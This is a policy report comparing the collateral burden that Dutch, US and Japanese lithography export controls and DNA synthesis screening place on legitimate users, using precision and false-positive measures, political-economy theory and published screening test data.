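# The burden on legitimate users of lithography export controls and DNA synthesis screening

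## What the two controls do and whom they affect

Lithography export controls require companies to get a government licence before shipping certain chipmaking machines abroad. DNA synthesis screening is a check that companies run on orders for custom-made genetic material so that they can hold back any that might help someone build a pathogen or a toxin. Both controls cover dual-use technology, which has peaceful and harmful uses, so both hinder some people who use it peacefully.

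In this report, a legitimate user is a person or firm whose use is not the danger the control exists to prevent. The control's collateral burden is the cost, delay or refusal that falls on legitimate users. This burden may also weaken the control itself, because people who bear a heavy burden have reason to campaign for repeal and to look for ways around the control. Whether they do either is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between lithography machines and synthetic DNA.

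### How a lithography machine works

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a material that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating through optics that shrink it. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, and other machines etch the bare areas or add material to them. A complex chip takes dozens of these rounds, so the machine has to align each layer exactly with the last as well as draw fine lines.

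How fine the lines can be depends mainly on the light. Engineers estimate the smallest feature that a machine can print with a short formula:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is k times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. The factor k reflects the difficulty of the process, and its theoretical minimum for a single exposure is 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. At the minimum k, their smallest feature is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machines work in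 a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. The standard model has a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but the shorter wavelength still reduces the smallest feature to about 10 nanometres.

In practice the gap is narrower than those figures suggest. A plant with immersion machines can split a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and expose them one after another. Each extra exposure takes time and could introduce misalignment, but the combined pattern is finer than a single exposure could print. The same immersion machine can therefore make advanced chips or mature ones, the older kind common in cars, appliances and industrial equipment. By contrast, nobody needs an EUV machine to make mature chips.

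### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular customer. The Dutch version matters most because ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines, is Dutch. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), the first Dutch order on advanced chip tools, sets out the procedure. The exporter applies to customs and states what the item is, its final destination, who will receive it, who will use it and for what. Customs officers can ask for the sales contract, technical specifications or a declaration of end use. The government then grants the licence, grants it with conditions, or refuses it. An exporter can also file a trial application, using the application form from Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration.

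The minister may also withdraw a licence if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or if foreign and security policy calls for it. This happened to ASML within months. ASML reported in *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of its newer immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China. One licence can evidently cover several customers, so the number of licences can differ from the number of machines or buyers.

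The ministry expected only 24 applications when the duty began and 20 a year after that. When it extended the duty to older immersion machines, it expected nine more at first and then five a year, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). These forecasts, made before each rule took effect, suggest a few dozen decisions, each about very expensive equipment.

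### The lithography rules in late 2026

The Netherlands has required an export licence for ASML's NXT:2000i and all later immersion models since 1 September 2023, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). A year later the government added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company would now apply to the Dutch government for these licences instead of the US government. EUV machines also need a licence, and ASML has shipped none to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In April 2025 the Dutch government extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment, as it announced in *Klever* (2025).

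The licence requirement applies to every destination outside the European Union, so a machine for Taiwan needs a licence just as a machine for China does. *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) stresses that officials judge applications case by case and that the measure is "not an export ban".

In September 2025 the European Commission added the more precise immersion machines to the EU's common list of dual-use goods, and the Dutch government removed them from its own list with effect from 15 November, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The less precise immersion machines, which came under the licensing requirement in 2024, stay on the national list. A threshold for how accurately a machine lays one layer over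 another separates the two groups. Certain equipment for cleaning, deposition and inspection also stays on the national list. Little changed for exporters, because customs converted their existing licences without a new application.

The United States restricts exports of chipmaking tools to named destinations. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, first restricted these tools for China in October 2022 and later added Macau because goods might pass from there to the mainland (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) sets out the American approach most fully. It requires exporters to have a licence to send listed tools to Macau or to any country in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

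The agency also claims authority over tools made by foreign companies. US law can apply to the sale of a listed tool if a foreign firm built it with American technology or software, or if it contains a chip made in a plant with American equipment. The agency presumes that any chip meets this test. It makes a large exception for tools shipped from a list of partner countries or from countries with equivalent controls, unless the exporter has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The exception leaves the licensing of many foreign-made tools to the governments of the countries where the toolmakers are.

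Two further American controls depend on the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of firms that it considers a security risk, and a special mark on that list means that more kinds of foreign-made equipment need a licence when a marked firm is involved. Under the bureau's end-use control, an exporter may also need a licence for an otherwise ordinary item listed in its regulations if someone in China will use it to develop or produce chipmaking equipment.

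In July 2023, Japan, home of the lithography makers Nikon and Canon, began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including immersion lithography. The MATCH Act, still a bill in the US Congress in November 2026, would press Japan and the Netherlands to align with American restrictions.

### One DNA order, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory working on a vaccine wants a gene for the surface protein of a dangerous virus. It can order the gene much as it orders any other supply. A researcher designs the sequence on a computer, as a string of the four letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, and sends it to a company that makes the molecule and mails it back. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), by staff of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, describes how such an order usually proceeds.

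The company, or a contractor, first compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to the harm done by a pathogen or toxin. The US health department recommends screening that can detect matches as short as 50 nucleotides, or letters. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the department's preparedness office, ASPR, notes that the 2010 guidance set the length at 200 and covered only double-stranded DNA from regulated agents. The newer guidance also covers single-stranded DNA and RNA, and harmful sequences from unregulated agents. A shorter window makes it harder to order a dangerous gene in pieces without being detected, but it also makes harmless sequences more likely to match an entry in the database.

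If the software finds a match, it flags the order and a person reviews what the matching stretch does. The flag may be a false alarm, because related organisms share many genes and a harmless bacterium can carry a stretch that also occurs in a deadly one. Once the reviewer recognises a false alarm, the order can go ahead. The commission's staff noted that experts have no consensus on the full set of sequences that merit concern, and that the right level of concern may depend on which part of a virus a customer orders and how much of it.

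In the vaccine laboratory's case the match is real, so the company moves on to customer screening, which means checking who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate use. The company might look for the researcher's published work, confirm the address and ask the institution what the project is. An order that contains a sequence of concern but comes from someone with a legitimate use for it is a legitimate flagged order. Unlike a false alarm, this kind of flag would remain even with better software, so the only remedy is a quicker way for honest customers to show who they are.

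The company then either makes and ships the DNA or declines the order, and it may alert the authorities. The health department has advised American companies to decline orders that raise concern and report them to the FBI. It also recommends that anyone who passes a sequence of concern to someone else verify the recipient and keep a record. Makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the user's own laboratory, should have each sequence checked before the machine makes it and should vet buyers.

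This is good practice, but US law did not require screening in April 2024, when the commission's staff wrote, and many orders went through without it. The government issued a new screening policy in November 2026.

### What each control sorts by

The chip-tool control sorts by destination and machine, while screening sorts by sequence and customer. Most of the comparison rests on this difference.

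A DNA synthesis company can read the sequence a customer orders before making it. If the sequence is harmless, the company can see that, usually without asking the customer to explain. An official deciding whether to license the export of an immersion lithography machine can't check its use this way, because the same machine can print chips for washing machines or missiles, and the buyer can keep changing what it prints for as long as it runs. The licence application asks about end use, but the answer is a promise about future conduct inside a factory abroad. Screening has a weaker version of this problem, since a researcher with good credentials could still misuse the DNA, but it arises only for orders that contain a worrying sequence.

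Lithography controls cover the machines that make chips, not the finished chips. No lithography rule stops a phone maker in Germany or India from buying a processor that a Taiwanese plant printed with EUV.

Separate American rules restrict the high-performance chips that train and run large AI systems or go into supercomputers. These rules have been spreading to more countries. Holland & Knight, a law firm, reports in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that since 19 November 2026 such chips have needed a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. An AI company in Kuala Lumpur may well feel restricted, but by the chip controls rather than the lithography controls.

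### The dangers, and the people in the way

The two controls also guard against different kinds of adversary. Screening is meant to stop an individual or small group from buying the genetic material of a pathogen or toxin. The commission's staff said it will not stop a sophisticated actor, who could make the DNA without a commercial supplier. They thought it most useful against accidental orders and unsophisticated people who try to buy the material directly. Only particular orders are dangerous, and anyone who places other orders is a legitimate user almost by definition.

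Chip-tool controls target a state's capabilities. The Dutch government fears that advanced chips will go into sophisticated weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the same dangers and adds AI for military use, cyberweapons and mass surveillance. It also points to China's Military-Civil Fusion policy, which aims to turn civilian innovation to military use. On that view, a Chinese plant with no military customers can still add to the danger, because what its engineers learn can reach the military. The agency treats an independent Chinese chip-tool industry as a threat for the same reason.

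Both governments say they want to spare ordinary trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its controls as calibrated to target advanced production without significantly harming global commercial supply chains. The table lists the legitimate users whom the controls may still affect.

| Control | Legitimate users | What they may face |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tools | ASML, other toolmakers and their suppliers | Licence applications, lost sales, licences that a government later withdraws |
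| Chip tools | Plants in China and other restricted countries that make mature chips | Delay or refusal for machines that could also print advanced chips |
| Chip tools | Plants in unrestricted countries outside the EU | A licence step before a Dutch machine can ship |
| Chip tools | Makers of cars, appliances and industrial equipment | Higher prices or shortages, if plants that supply them cannot get equipment |
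| DNA screening | Researchers who study pathogens, toxins, vaccines or treatments | Questions about identity and purpose, sometimes refusal |
| DNA screening | Researchers whose harmless sequences resemble a hazard | A wait while someone reviews the flag |
| DNA screening | DNA companies and resellers | The cost of software, reviewers and records, and the loss of refused orders |
| DNA screening | Makers and owners of benchtop synthesizers | Checks on the buyer and on each sequence |

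It is hard to say whether plants in restricted countries are legitimate users. A Chinese factory that makes chips for car brakes is one if the danger is the use of particular chips in weapons, but its status is much less clear if the danger is China's overall skill at making chips. Someone who holds the broader view will count far fewer legitimate users among the firms that the control turns away. There is no comparable dispute about the vaccine laboratory.

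## How to measure a control's burden on legitimate users

Two ratios describe how many harmless uses a control catches. Precision is the share of dangerous uses among everything the control stops or holds. An official reviewing held orders needs this ratio because it is the chance that any one of them is dangerous. The false-positive rate is the share of all legitimate uses that the control stops or holds. For a researcher about to place a harmless order, it is the chance that the company will hold it.

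### Why rare misuse makes precision low

Precision depends on the false-positive rate and on two other quantities. The base rate is the share of all uses that are dangerous, and the detection rate is the share of dangerous uses that the control catches. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

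A control's precision is the number of dangerous uses it catches divided by the number of all uses it catches, dangerous and legitimate. When misuse is very rare, legitimate uses outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a small false-positive rate means the control catches far more legitimate uses than dangerous ones.

Suppose DNA companies receive one million orders in a year and one of them is malicious. Their software detects 95% of malicious orders and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It will flag about 5,000 orders, of which 0.95 on average are malicious, so precision is about 0.02%. A flag raises the chance that an order is malicious from one in a million to about one in 5,300, but the order is still almost certainly harmless.

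Even if the software caught every malicious order, only about 0.02% of the orders it flagged would be malicious. For half of the flagged orders to be malicious, it could flag only about one in every million harmless orders. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that detects intruders on computer networks.

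The best-known worked example is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which compares two uses of a hypothetical lie detector test that catches half of all liars. When police give it to suspects who, on other evidence, have a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. When a security agency gives it to all its staff, of whom one in 1,000 is a serious risk, only 0.4% of those who fail are lying. The council found that the base rate, the proportion of liars among the people tested, affects the ratio of false to true positives far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it. The figures come from a simple statistical model, and the council warned readers not to take them literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

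Better software can remove false alarms, but it would still flag legitimate orders like the vaccine laboratory's. If such orders make up 0.1% of all harmless ones, a program with no false alarms would flag about 1,000 of them, and its precision would still be only about 0.1%.

A second check that uses different information raises precision much further. If staff who look into the customer clear 99% of the 5,000 harmless orders and never clear the malicious one, they will refuse about 50 harmless orders. Precision among refusals is then nearly 2%, a hundred times the precision among flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies rules for the corresponding choice in network security, where acting on every alarm is costly because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

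### The same measures for a barred machine

Now suppose a government refuses an export licence for a lithography machine that would have printed 100,000 wafers in a year, 10% of them with chips for weapons. The refusal has a precision of 10%, but its false-positive rate is 100% because the plant can't use the machine for any of the harmless wafers. The plant may still be able to print those wafers on other equipment at a higher cost.

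| Hypothetical case | DNA screening | Barred lithography machine |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 1,000,000 orders | 100,000 wafers |
| Dangerous uses | 1 | 10,000 |
| Harmless uses stopped or held | About 5,000 | 90,000 |
| Precision | About 0.02% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 100% |

The two measures rank the controls in opposite orders. The refusal is about 500 times better than the screening by precision, but 200 times worse by false-positive rate. Quoting only the 0.02% precision can make DNA screening look indiscriminate, while quoting only the 0.5% false-positive rate can make it look almost free of error.

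The result for the machine also depends on which users one counts. The 100% covers only the wafers this machine would have printed. If 19 similar machines elsewhere got their licences and printed only harmless wafers, the refusal would affect 4.5% of all harmless wafers. With 179 such machines, the rate would fall to 0.5%, the same as for the DNA orders. Both counts are defensible, but the wider one averages one plant's total loss with many plants that lost nothing.

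The definition of danger matters even more. If the danger is China's overall skill at making chips, every wafer from the barred machine adds to it, so precision is 100% and there are no false positives. If only chips for weapons are dangerous, the same production data give a precision of 10%.

Neither ratio measures how much harm a control prevents. Stopping one order that could start an epidemic might justify five thousand short delays. A control may also deter people it would never have caught. The National Research Council noted that a lie-detector programme that fails almost nobody could still deter spies, especially if they did not know how lenient it was. A control with low precision therefore burdens many legitimate users for each threat it catches, but it may still be justified.

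### Adding up delay, cost and refusal

A false positive can mean a day's delay, a bill for paperwork or the loss of a project, so a count of false positives can't measure the burden by itself. A simple formula adds the severity:

total burden = users × (cost to each + share flagged × cost per flag)

"Users" here means legitimate users, counted in the units the control handles, such as orders or licence applications. The "cost to each" is the burden on every user, including those who are never flagged. The "cost per flag" is the average burden of the delay, extra work or refusal that follows when the control flags a user.

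For the million DNA orders, suppose that screening adds $1 to the price of each order. Suppose also that a delay costs the customer $100 and a refusal costs $10,000. With 4,950 delays and 50 refusals, the average cost per flag is about $200, and the total burden is:

1,000,000 × ($1 + 0.005 × $200) = $2 million

Half of this comes from the charge on orders that the software never flagged. Most customers whose orders were flagged lose little, but the 50 wrongful refusals, 1% of the flags, account for about half of the cost of flagging. A company could reduce the burden about as much by halving wrongful refusals as by halving delays, even though there are 99 times as many delays.

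Refusals can account for almost all of the burden of lithography licensing. Suppose ten chip plants with harmless aims each apply to buy a lithography machine. Each application costs $50,000 to prepare, the government refuses half, and each refusal costs the plant $100 million in lost profit. The total burden is just over $500 million, of which paperwork makes up only $500,000. Approving one more application would reduce the burden by about a fifth, far more than simplifying the forms could.

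The burden of refusing a machine is the profit that the toolmaker and the plant each lose compared with their next best option. It is not the machine's price, because the toolmaker saves the cost of building it and the plant keeps its money. The formula also leaves out people who never apply. The National Research Council raised the possibility that fear of a false result would deter good candidates from security work. Similarly, a researcher might drop a project on a dangerous virus, or a plant might choose a less capable machine, and neither would appear in any record of flags or refusals.

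### How costs turn into political opposition

How a burden is distributed may predict opposition better than its total size does. Vilfredo Pareto imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. The winner will work hard for the measure, and the losers will barely resist. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) turned this intuition into a theory. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. In a large group, one person's effort makes almost no difference to the outcome, so a rational, self-interested member will leave the work to others. A small group is more likely to act because each member has a larger stake and more influence on the outcome.

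Olson used this to explain why individual industries lobby so effectively. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. He described a very large firm with a political interest of its own as a "group of one", which has no other members to leave the lobbying to. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, is close to this position. Under Olson's theory, we would expect ASML to lobby hard against a rule that costs it sales, and thousands of biologists to put up with a small delay each.

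Large groups that already have an organisation are an important exception. American farmers joined their local Farm Bureaus partly because members got technical advice first, and the national federation became a powerful lobby as a by-product. Universities and scientific societies might likewise lobby for biologists, who belong to them for reasons unrelated to DNA screening.

Olson also saw limits to business influence. An industry tends to win on narrow questions, such as a tariff or a tax rule, where it is often the only organised group. It is much less successful on questions that divide the whole country, where other large organisations oppose it. A toolmaker may therefore be able to influence the technical threshold in an export rule but have little influence over whether its government restricts trade with China at all.

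In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) challenged Olson's claim that small groups have the advantage. In their model, rival groups compete for a prize, and each extra unit of effort is harder for a member than the last. If the difficulty rises steeply enough, the larger group is more likely to win, even when its members must divide the prize, because a thousand people can each spare an hour far more easily than ten people can each spare a hundred. The larger group's advantage shrinks when groups lobby with money, since a wealthy firm may be able to spend its millionth dollar almost as easily as its first. Olson's theory therefore probably fits toolmakers better than researchers, whose influence it may underestimate because they give time when they write letters and answer consultations.

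The political scientist James Q. Wilson looked at benefits as well as costs. He distinguished four kinds of politics, which DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, summarises:

- Costs and benefits both spread widely: majoritarian politics.
- Costs and benefits both concentrated on particular groups: interest-group politics.
- Costs spread widely and benefits concentrated: client politics.
- Costs concentrated and benefits spread widely: entrepreneurial politics.

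Both controls fit the last type fairly well. Their main benefit, protection from weapons or disease, goes to whole populations, while toolmakers and DNA companies bear costs they can easily see. Such measures do pass, although Olson's reasoning suggests that they rarely should. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) reports Wilson's explanation that new policies usually follow a crisis, a change in public opinion or unusual leadership, and that organised groups can seldom bring about or prevent such changes by themselves. In the 1960s, for example, Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised manufacturers. Later revisions depend more on who gains and who loses. Political durability is therefore best judged by what happens after adoption, when firms can seek exemptions, delays, higher thresholds or lax enforcement.

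A regulated firm may also benefit from a rule. In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) found in environmental cases that regulation tended to be stable when the regulated firms gained from it, and unstable when a few firms paid for benefits that went to everyone. They suggested compensating the losers. A DNA company that already screens its orders could benefit from a legal duty to screen, because competitors that don't screen would have to bear the same cost. A toolmaker that loses sales to China gets no similar benefit unless the rules also bind its foreign rivals.

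Wilson's scheme is hard to apply here for two reasons. DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. Carmakers, for instance, can't easily tell whether a refused export licence will one day leave them short of chips. Gustavsson objected that Wilson had not settled which baseline to measure costs and benefits against. An export control is a cost to a toolmaker compared with free trade, but if the baseline is a control that has stood for years, relaxing it is a gain to the toolmaker and the public bears any added risk. The same rule therefore moves from one of Wilson's types to another as people get used to it.

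The size of the burden may also matter less than how absurd a single case looks. According to DeLong, Wilson noted that agencies fear ridicule almost as much as catastrophe, because a silly rule can turn people who normally take no interest into opponents. The American workplace safety agency got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats than for its important decisions. One absurd refusal to make a harmless gene might do more political damage than 5,000 short delays.

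The claim that burdensome controls provoke lobbying that gets them relaxed would be in doubt if firms with large, concentrated losses rarely lobbied, or lobbied for years without changing the rules. It would also be in doubt if governments relaxed controls mainly for other reasons, such as a diplomatic bargain, and did so just as often when the burden was light. A repeal led by thousands of researchers with small individual losses would count against Olson's version of the claim and in favour of Esteban and Ray's.

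### When a workaround pays for itself

Burden may also weaken a control by creating customers for a way around it. The workaround could be illegal, such as a smuggling network, or legal, such as a new manufacturer outside the control's reach. Either way, someone has to pay to set it up before the first sale. A simple model shows why harmless users could matter to whether anyone does:

a workaround is viable if excluded users × (what each would pay − the running cost of serving each) > fixed cost

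Suppose a government has barred 40 plants from buying a machine, including four with dangerous aims, and a substitute would cost $10 billion to develop. Each plant would pay $300 million more for the substitute than it costs to build and service its machines. Together the 40 plants would contribute $12 billion, enough to cover development, while the four dangerous plants alone would contribute only $1.2 billion. By barring the 36 harmless plants, the government has given a new supplier most of its market, and that supplier can then sell to the dangerous plants too.

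In this model, evasion begins abruptly once the burden passes a threshold. The substitute becomes profitable only when the government bars a 34th plant. A heavy burden could therefore last for years with no visible workaround, and a small tightening could then produce one.

Fixed costs in the chip industry are large. Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy and High-Tech Manufacturing*, put the cost of building and equipping a leading-edge chip plant at under $1 billion before the 2000s and over $10 billion in the 2020s. ITIF, an American think tank that wants trade policy to prioritize market access for advanced industries, argues in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) that chip companies need large markets to recover such costs, and that controls shrink the market for American firms. If so, controls would help Chinese rivals recover their fixed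 costs by giving them the customers that foreign companies are no longer allowed to serve.

DNA screening gives far fewer people a reason to look for a way around it. In the example of a million orders, customers would pay at most about $1 million a year to escape every delay and refusal. But the fixed cost of a workaround may also be tiny. An existing DNA company can skip screening without building anything, and saves money by doing so. A light burden therefore does not guarantee that people won't evade a control when the workaround is cheap.

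The model is only an illustration. It assumes that the excluded users all want much the same product and that the substitute is good enough for them. It also assumes that an investor can foresee their demand and raise the money for development, since each excluded plant would rather let the others pay. Enforcement must not add too much to the supplier's costs, and the supplier must be willing to sell to dangerous users once it is in business. Finally, the model treats the workaround as a commercial venture that must cover its own costs.

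The last assumption is the most doubtful for chip tools, because a government that wants its own industry can pay the fixed cost itself. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes Chinese substitution to massive public investment, government purchasing rules and a sense that foreign supply has become risky. Demand from harmless customers might then speed up substitution without being necessary for it. Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, compares Chinese makers of solar-cell equipment with Chinese makers of chip equipment and concludes that their results differ mainly because chip tools are much more complex, rather than because of the presence or absence of export controls. In the model's terms, complexity raises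 the fixed cost, and this may matter more than how many customers a control turns away.

These disagreements suggest what evidence could refute the link from burden to evasion. If Chinese firms replaced foreign tools just as quickly in product lines that no government had restricted, the controls would not be the cause of the replacement. If a substitute appeared when only military plants were short of machines, demand from harmless users would not have been necessary to produce it. If a control heavily burdened harmless users and they still did not buy a workable, affordable alternative, that would also count against the link.

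## How often screening flags harmless DNA orders

Screening software can flag a harmless order by mistake (a false alarm) or because of a real match (a legitimate flagged order). The best data on real orders suggest that good software now raises few false alarms, and that most flagged orders come from researchers who work with dangerous organisms or their close relatives. The two kinds of flag together usually affect less than 5% of sequences.

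### How the software finds a match

Most screening software uses similarity search. It cuts the ordered sequence into overlapping windows of a fixed length, such as letters 1 to 200, then 2 to 201, and so on, and finds the closest match to each window in a database of hazardous and harmless sequences. It also translates the DNA into protein and compares that, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

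*For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, a guide to the 2024 US screening framework from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains which stretches of an ordered sequence count as sequences of concern. A stretch, or window, counts if its best match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an identical sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. The framework set the window at 200 letters and planned to cut it to 50 in October 2026.

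*Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, meaning that software should clear an order only when it is very likely to be safe. Developers who follow this principle will accept some flags on harmless orders to avoid missing a dangerous one.

SecureDNA, a free screening system from a Swiss foundation, looks for exact matches instead. Its developers split each hazard's sequence into short fragments of 30 or 42 DNA letters, or 20 protein building blocks. For some fragments, they add variants that would probably still work. They then delete every fragment that also occurs in a harmless organism or a common laboratory sequence. The remaining fragments should be unique to hazards, so in principle a single match is enough to identify one.

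### Chance matches and family resemblance

A match could be pure coincidence, and shorter windows make coincidences more likely. For an order of random letters and software that accepts only exact matches, the expected number is:

expected chance matches = windows in the order × distinct fragments in the database ÷ 4^(window length)

The last term is the number of different sequences of that length that four letters can form. Suppose the order has 1,000 letters and the database holds 100 million distinct fragments. There are about 1.07 billion possible 15-letter fragments, and the database contains more than 9% of them. The order has 986 windows of that length, so we should expect about 92 chance matches. There are more than a billion billion possible 30-letter fragments, so only about one random order in 12 million would match anything in the database.

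Sequences of 50 letters almost never match by chance. Similarity search tolerates some mismatches, which makes chance matches more common, but not by enough to matter. Even if the software let any 10 of the 50 letters differ, only about one random order in 20,000 would match.

Most flags at 50 letters therefore occur because the ordered DNA really is related to a dangerous organism's DNA. Suppose a harmless bacterium has a 1,000-letter gene that differs from a dangerous relative's version at one letter in 20, with the differences scattered at random. About 73 of the gene's 951 windows of 50 letters would be identical in the two species, but probably none of its 200-letter windows would be.

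The software can still clear this order if its database includes the harmless bacterium. If the bacterium is missing, the dangerous relative is the only match and the software flags the order. This helps explain a claim in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the main paper by SecureDNA's developers. The paper states that similarity search wrongly flags more unregulated sequences as the window shrinks. The developers are promoting a rival method, but the arithmetic supports their claim.

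Some short matches occur between organisms that aren't closely related. In a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one program flagged a piece of DNA from T7, a virus that infects only bacteria. A 63-letter stretch, once translated into protein, resembled part of the Chikungunya virus, which infects people. The two viruses are not close relatives, so this looks like a chance resemblance that screening with a longer window would not have flagged.

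### What happened to 150,000 real sequences

The most informative study of real orders, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024), comes from SecureDNA's own developers. They ran the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The sample contained about 67 million DNA letters, some 61 million for biological research and 6 million for data storage, in which DNA letters encode computer files.

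For this analysis the developers kept the fragments that they would normally delete, so that they could count how many flags the deletion prevents.

| Result | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| No match | 96% |
| Match only to fragments that the system normally deletes | 2.6% |
| Match to a hazard-derived sequence in common laboratory use | 0.45% |
| Match to a potential hazard | 0.86% |

Deletion removed about two-thirds of all matches. SecureDNA notes the sequences in common laboratory use but lets them through. These include a stretch of cytomegalovirus DNA that biologists often use to switch genes on.

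The system would have let through about half of the sequences that matched a potential hazard, while alerting the company. It would have denied the rest, which made up 0.41% of the whole sample. Many of the denied sequences appeared to be repeat orders, in which one customer requested many variants of the same gene. Allowing for this, Baum and colleagues estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive a first denial. Staff at a DNA company can overrule a denial, but a denial on a benchtop synthesizer is final.

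The developers searched public databases for the origin of every flagged gene and reported no random false alarms. None of the data-storage DNA matched anything, which fits the calculation above, since files written in DNA should resemble random letters.

Baum and colleagues' count of zero false alarms depends on a strict definition, which treats a flag as false only if the gene has no close relationship to the hazard it matched. Among the sequences that matched a potential hazard, 24% most closely resembled a regulated virus or one that might cause a pandemic, and 5% could have made a harmless microbe toxic. Another 18% came from viruses that are merely close relatives of a listed hazard. The system would have denied all three groups.

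Nearly all the relatives can cause disease in people or animals, so the developers had some reason to count these denials as correct. But a researcher who had ordered a gene from an unregulated virus might consider the denial a mistake. If all these denials are counted as false alarms, the false-alarm rate rises from zero to about 0.15% of all sequences, which is still small, but more than a third of denials become mistakes.

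On either count, nearly all of the 600 or so denied genes were probably for legitimate work. The companies had already agreed to make them, and the study reports no malicious customer. We would expect this from Bayes' theorem, since misuse is so rare.

The sample could understate the burden because it contains only DNA that companies made, leaving out orders that they refused and orders that customers abandoned after being questioned. Privacy agreements also keep the data confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to check how each flag was classified.

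*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 5% of the sequences ordered from most companies are flagged. This is an upper limit, not an average, and it includes both false alarms and legitimate flags. Companies also differ in their software, settings and customers, so 0.41% and 5% could both be accurate.

### When a government laboratory orders smallpox fragments

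NIST learned by accident how one company handles a legitimate order that screening flags. The institute makes reference materials that laboratories use to check diagnostic tests, and in June 2025 it ordered three small rings of DNA containing short regions of mpox virus, variola virus (which causes smallpox) and related viruses. The company flagged the variola sequence and asked NIST to complete further customer checks.

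NIST then placed the same order with other companies. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, nine of the twelve orders led to follow-up before the company supplied the DNA. The other three went through without questions because the company did not screen, judged the sequence safe, or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

These twelve orders show that even a well-known government laboratory may have to explain itself repeatedly when the match is real. They all came from one unusual customer, so we can't estimate a rate from them.

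### Six programs on one test

NIST also built a test to compare false positives and detection directly. Laird and colleagues assembled 999 sequences, each 200 letters long. Of these, 499 came from genes that help regulated bacteria and viruses cause disease, and 500 came from bacteria and bacterial viruses that do not make people ill. Six programs labelled each sequence without being given its origin.

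NIST calls the detection rate sensitivity, and it hides the programs' names behind letters.

| Program | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| B | 96.6% | 0% |
| C | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| D | 99.8% | 3.3% |
| E | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| F | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Programs D and F caught the same share of dangerous sequences, but D flagged about 16 times as many harmless ones. On this test, a company that chose F over D would spare its customers most of D's false positives without catching fewer dangerous sequences.

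Of the 500 harmless sequences, 33 were flagged by at least one program. Seventeen of those were among the 50 sequences from *E. coli* K-12, a harmless strain that biologists use every day. K-12 is closely related to strains that cause severe food poisoning and are subject to US export controls. The only gene those controls cover is the one for Shiga toxin, but two programs flagged a piece of a K-12 gene for an enzyme that helps the cell extract energy from food.

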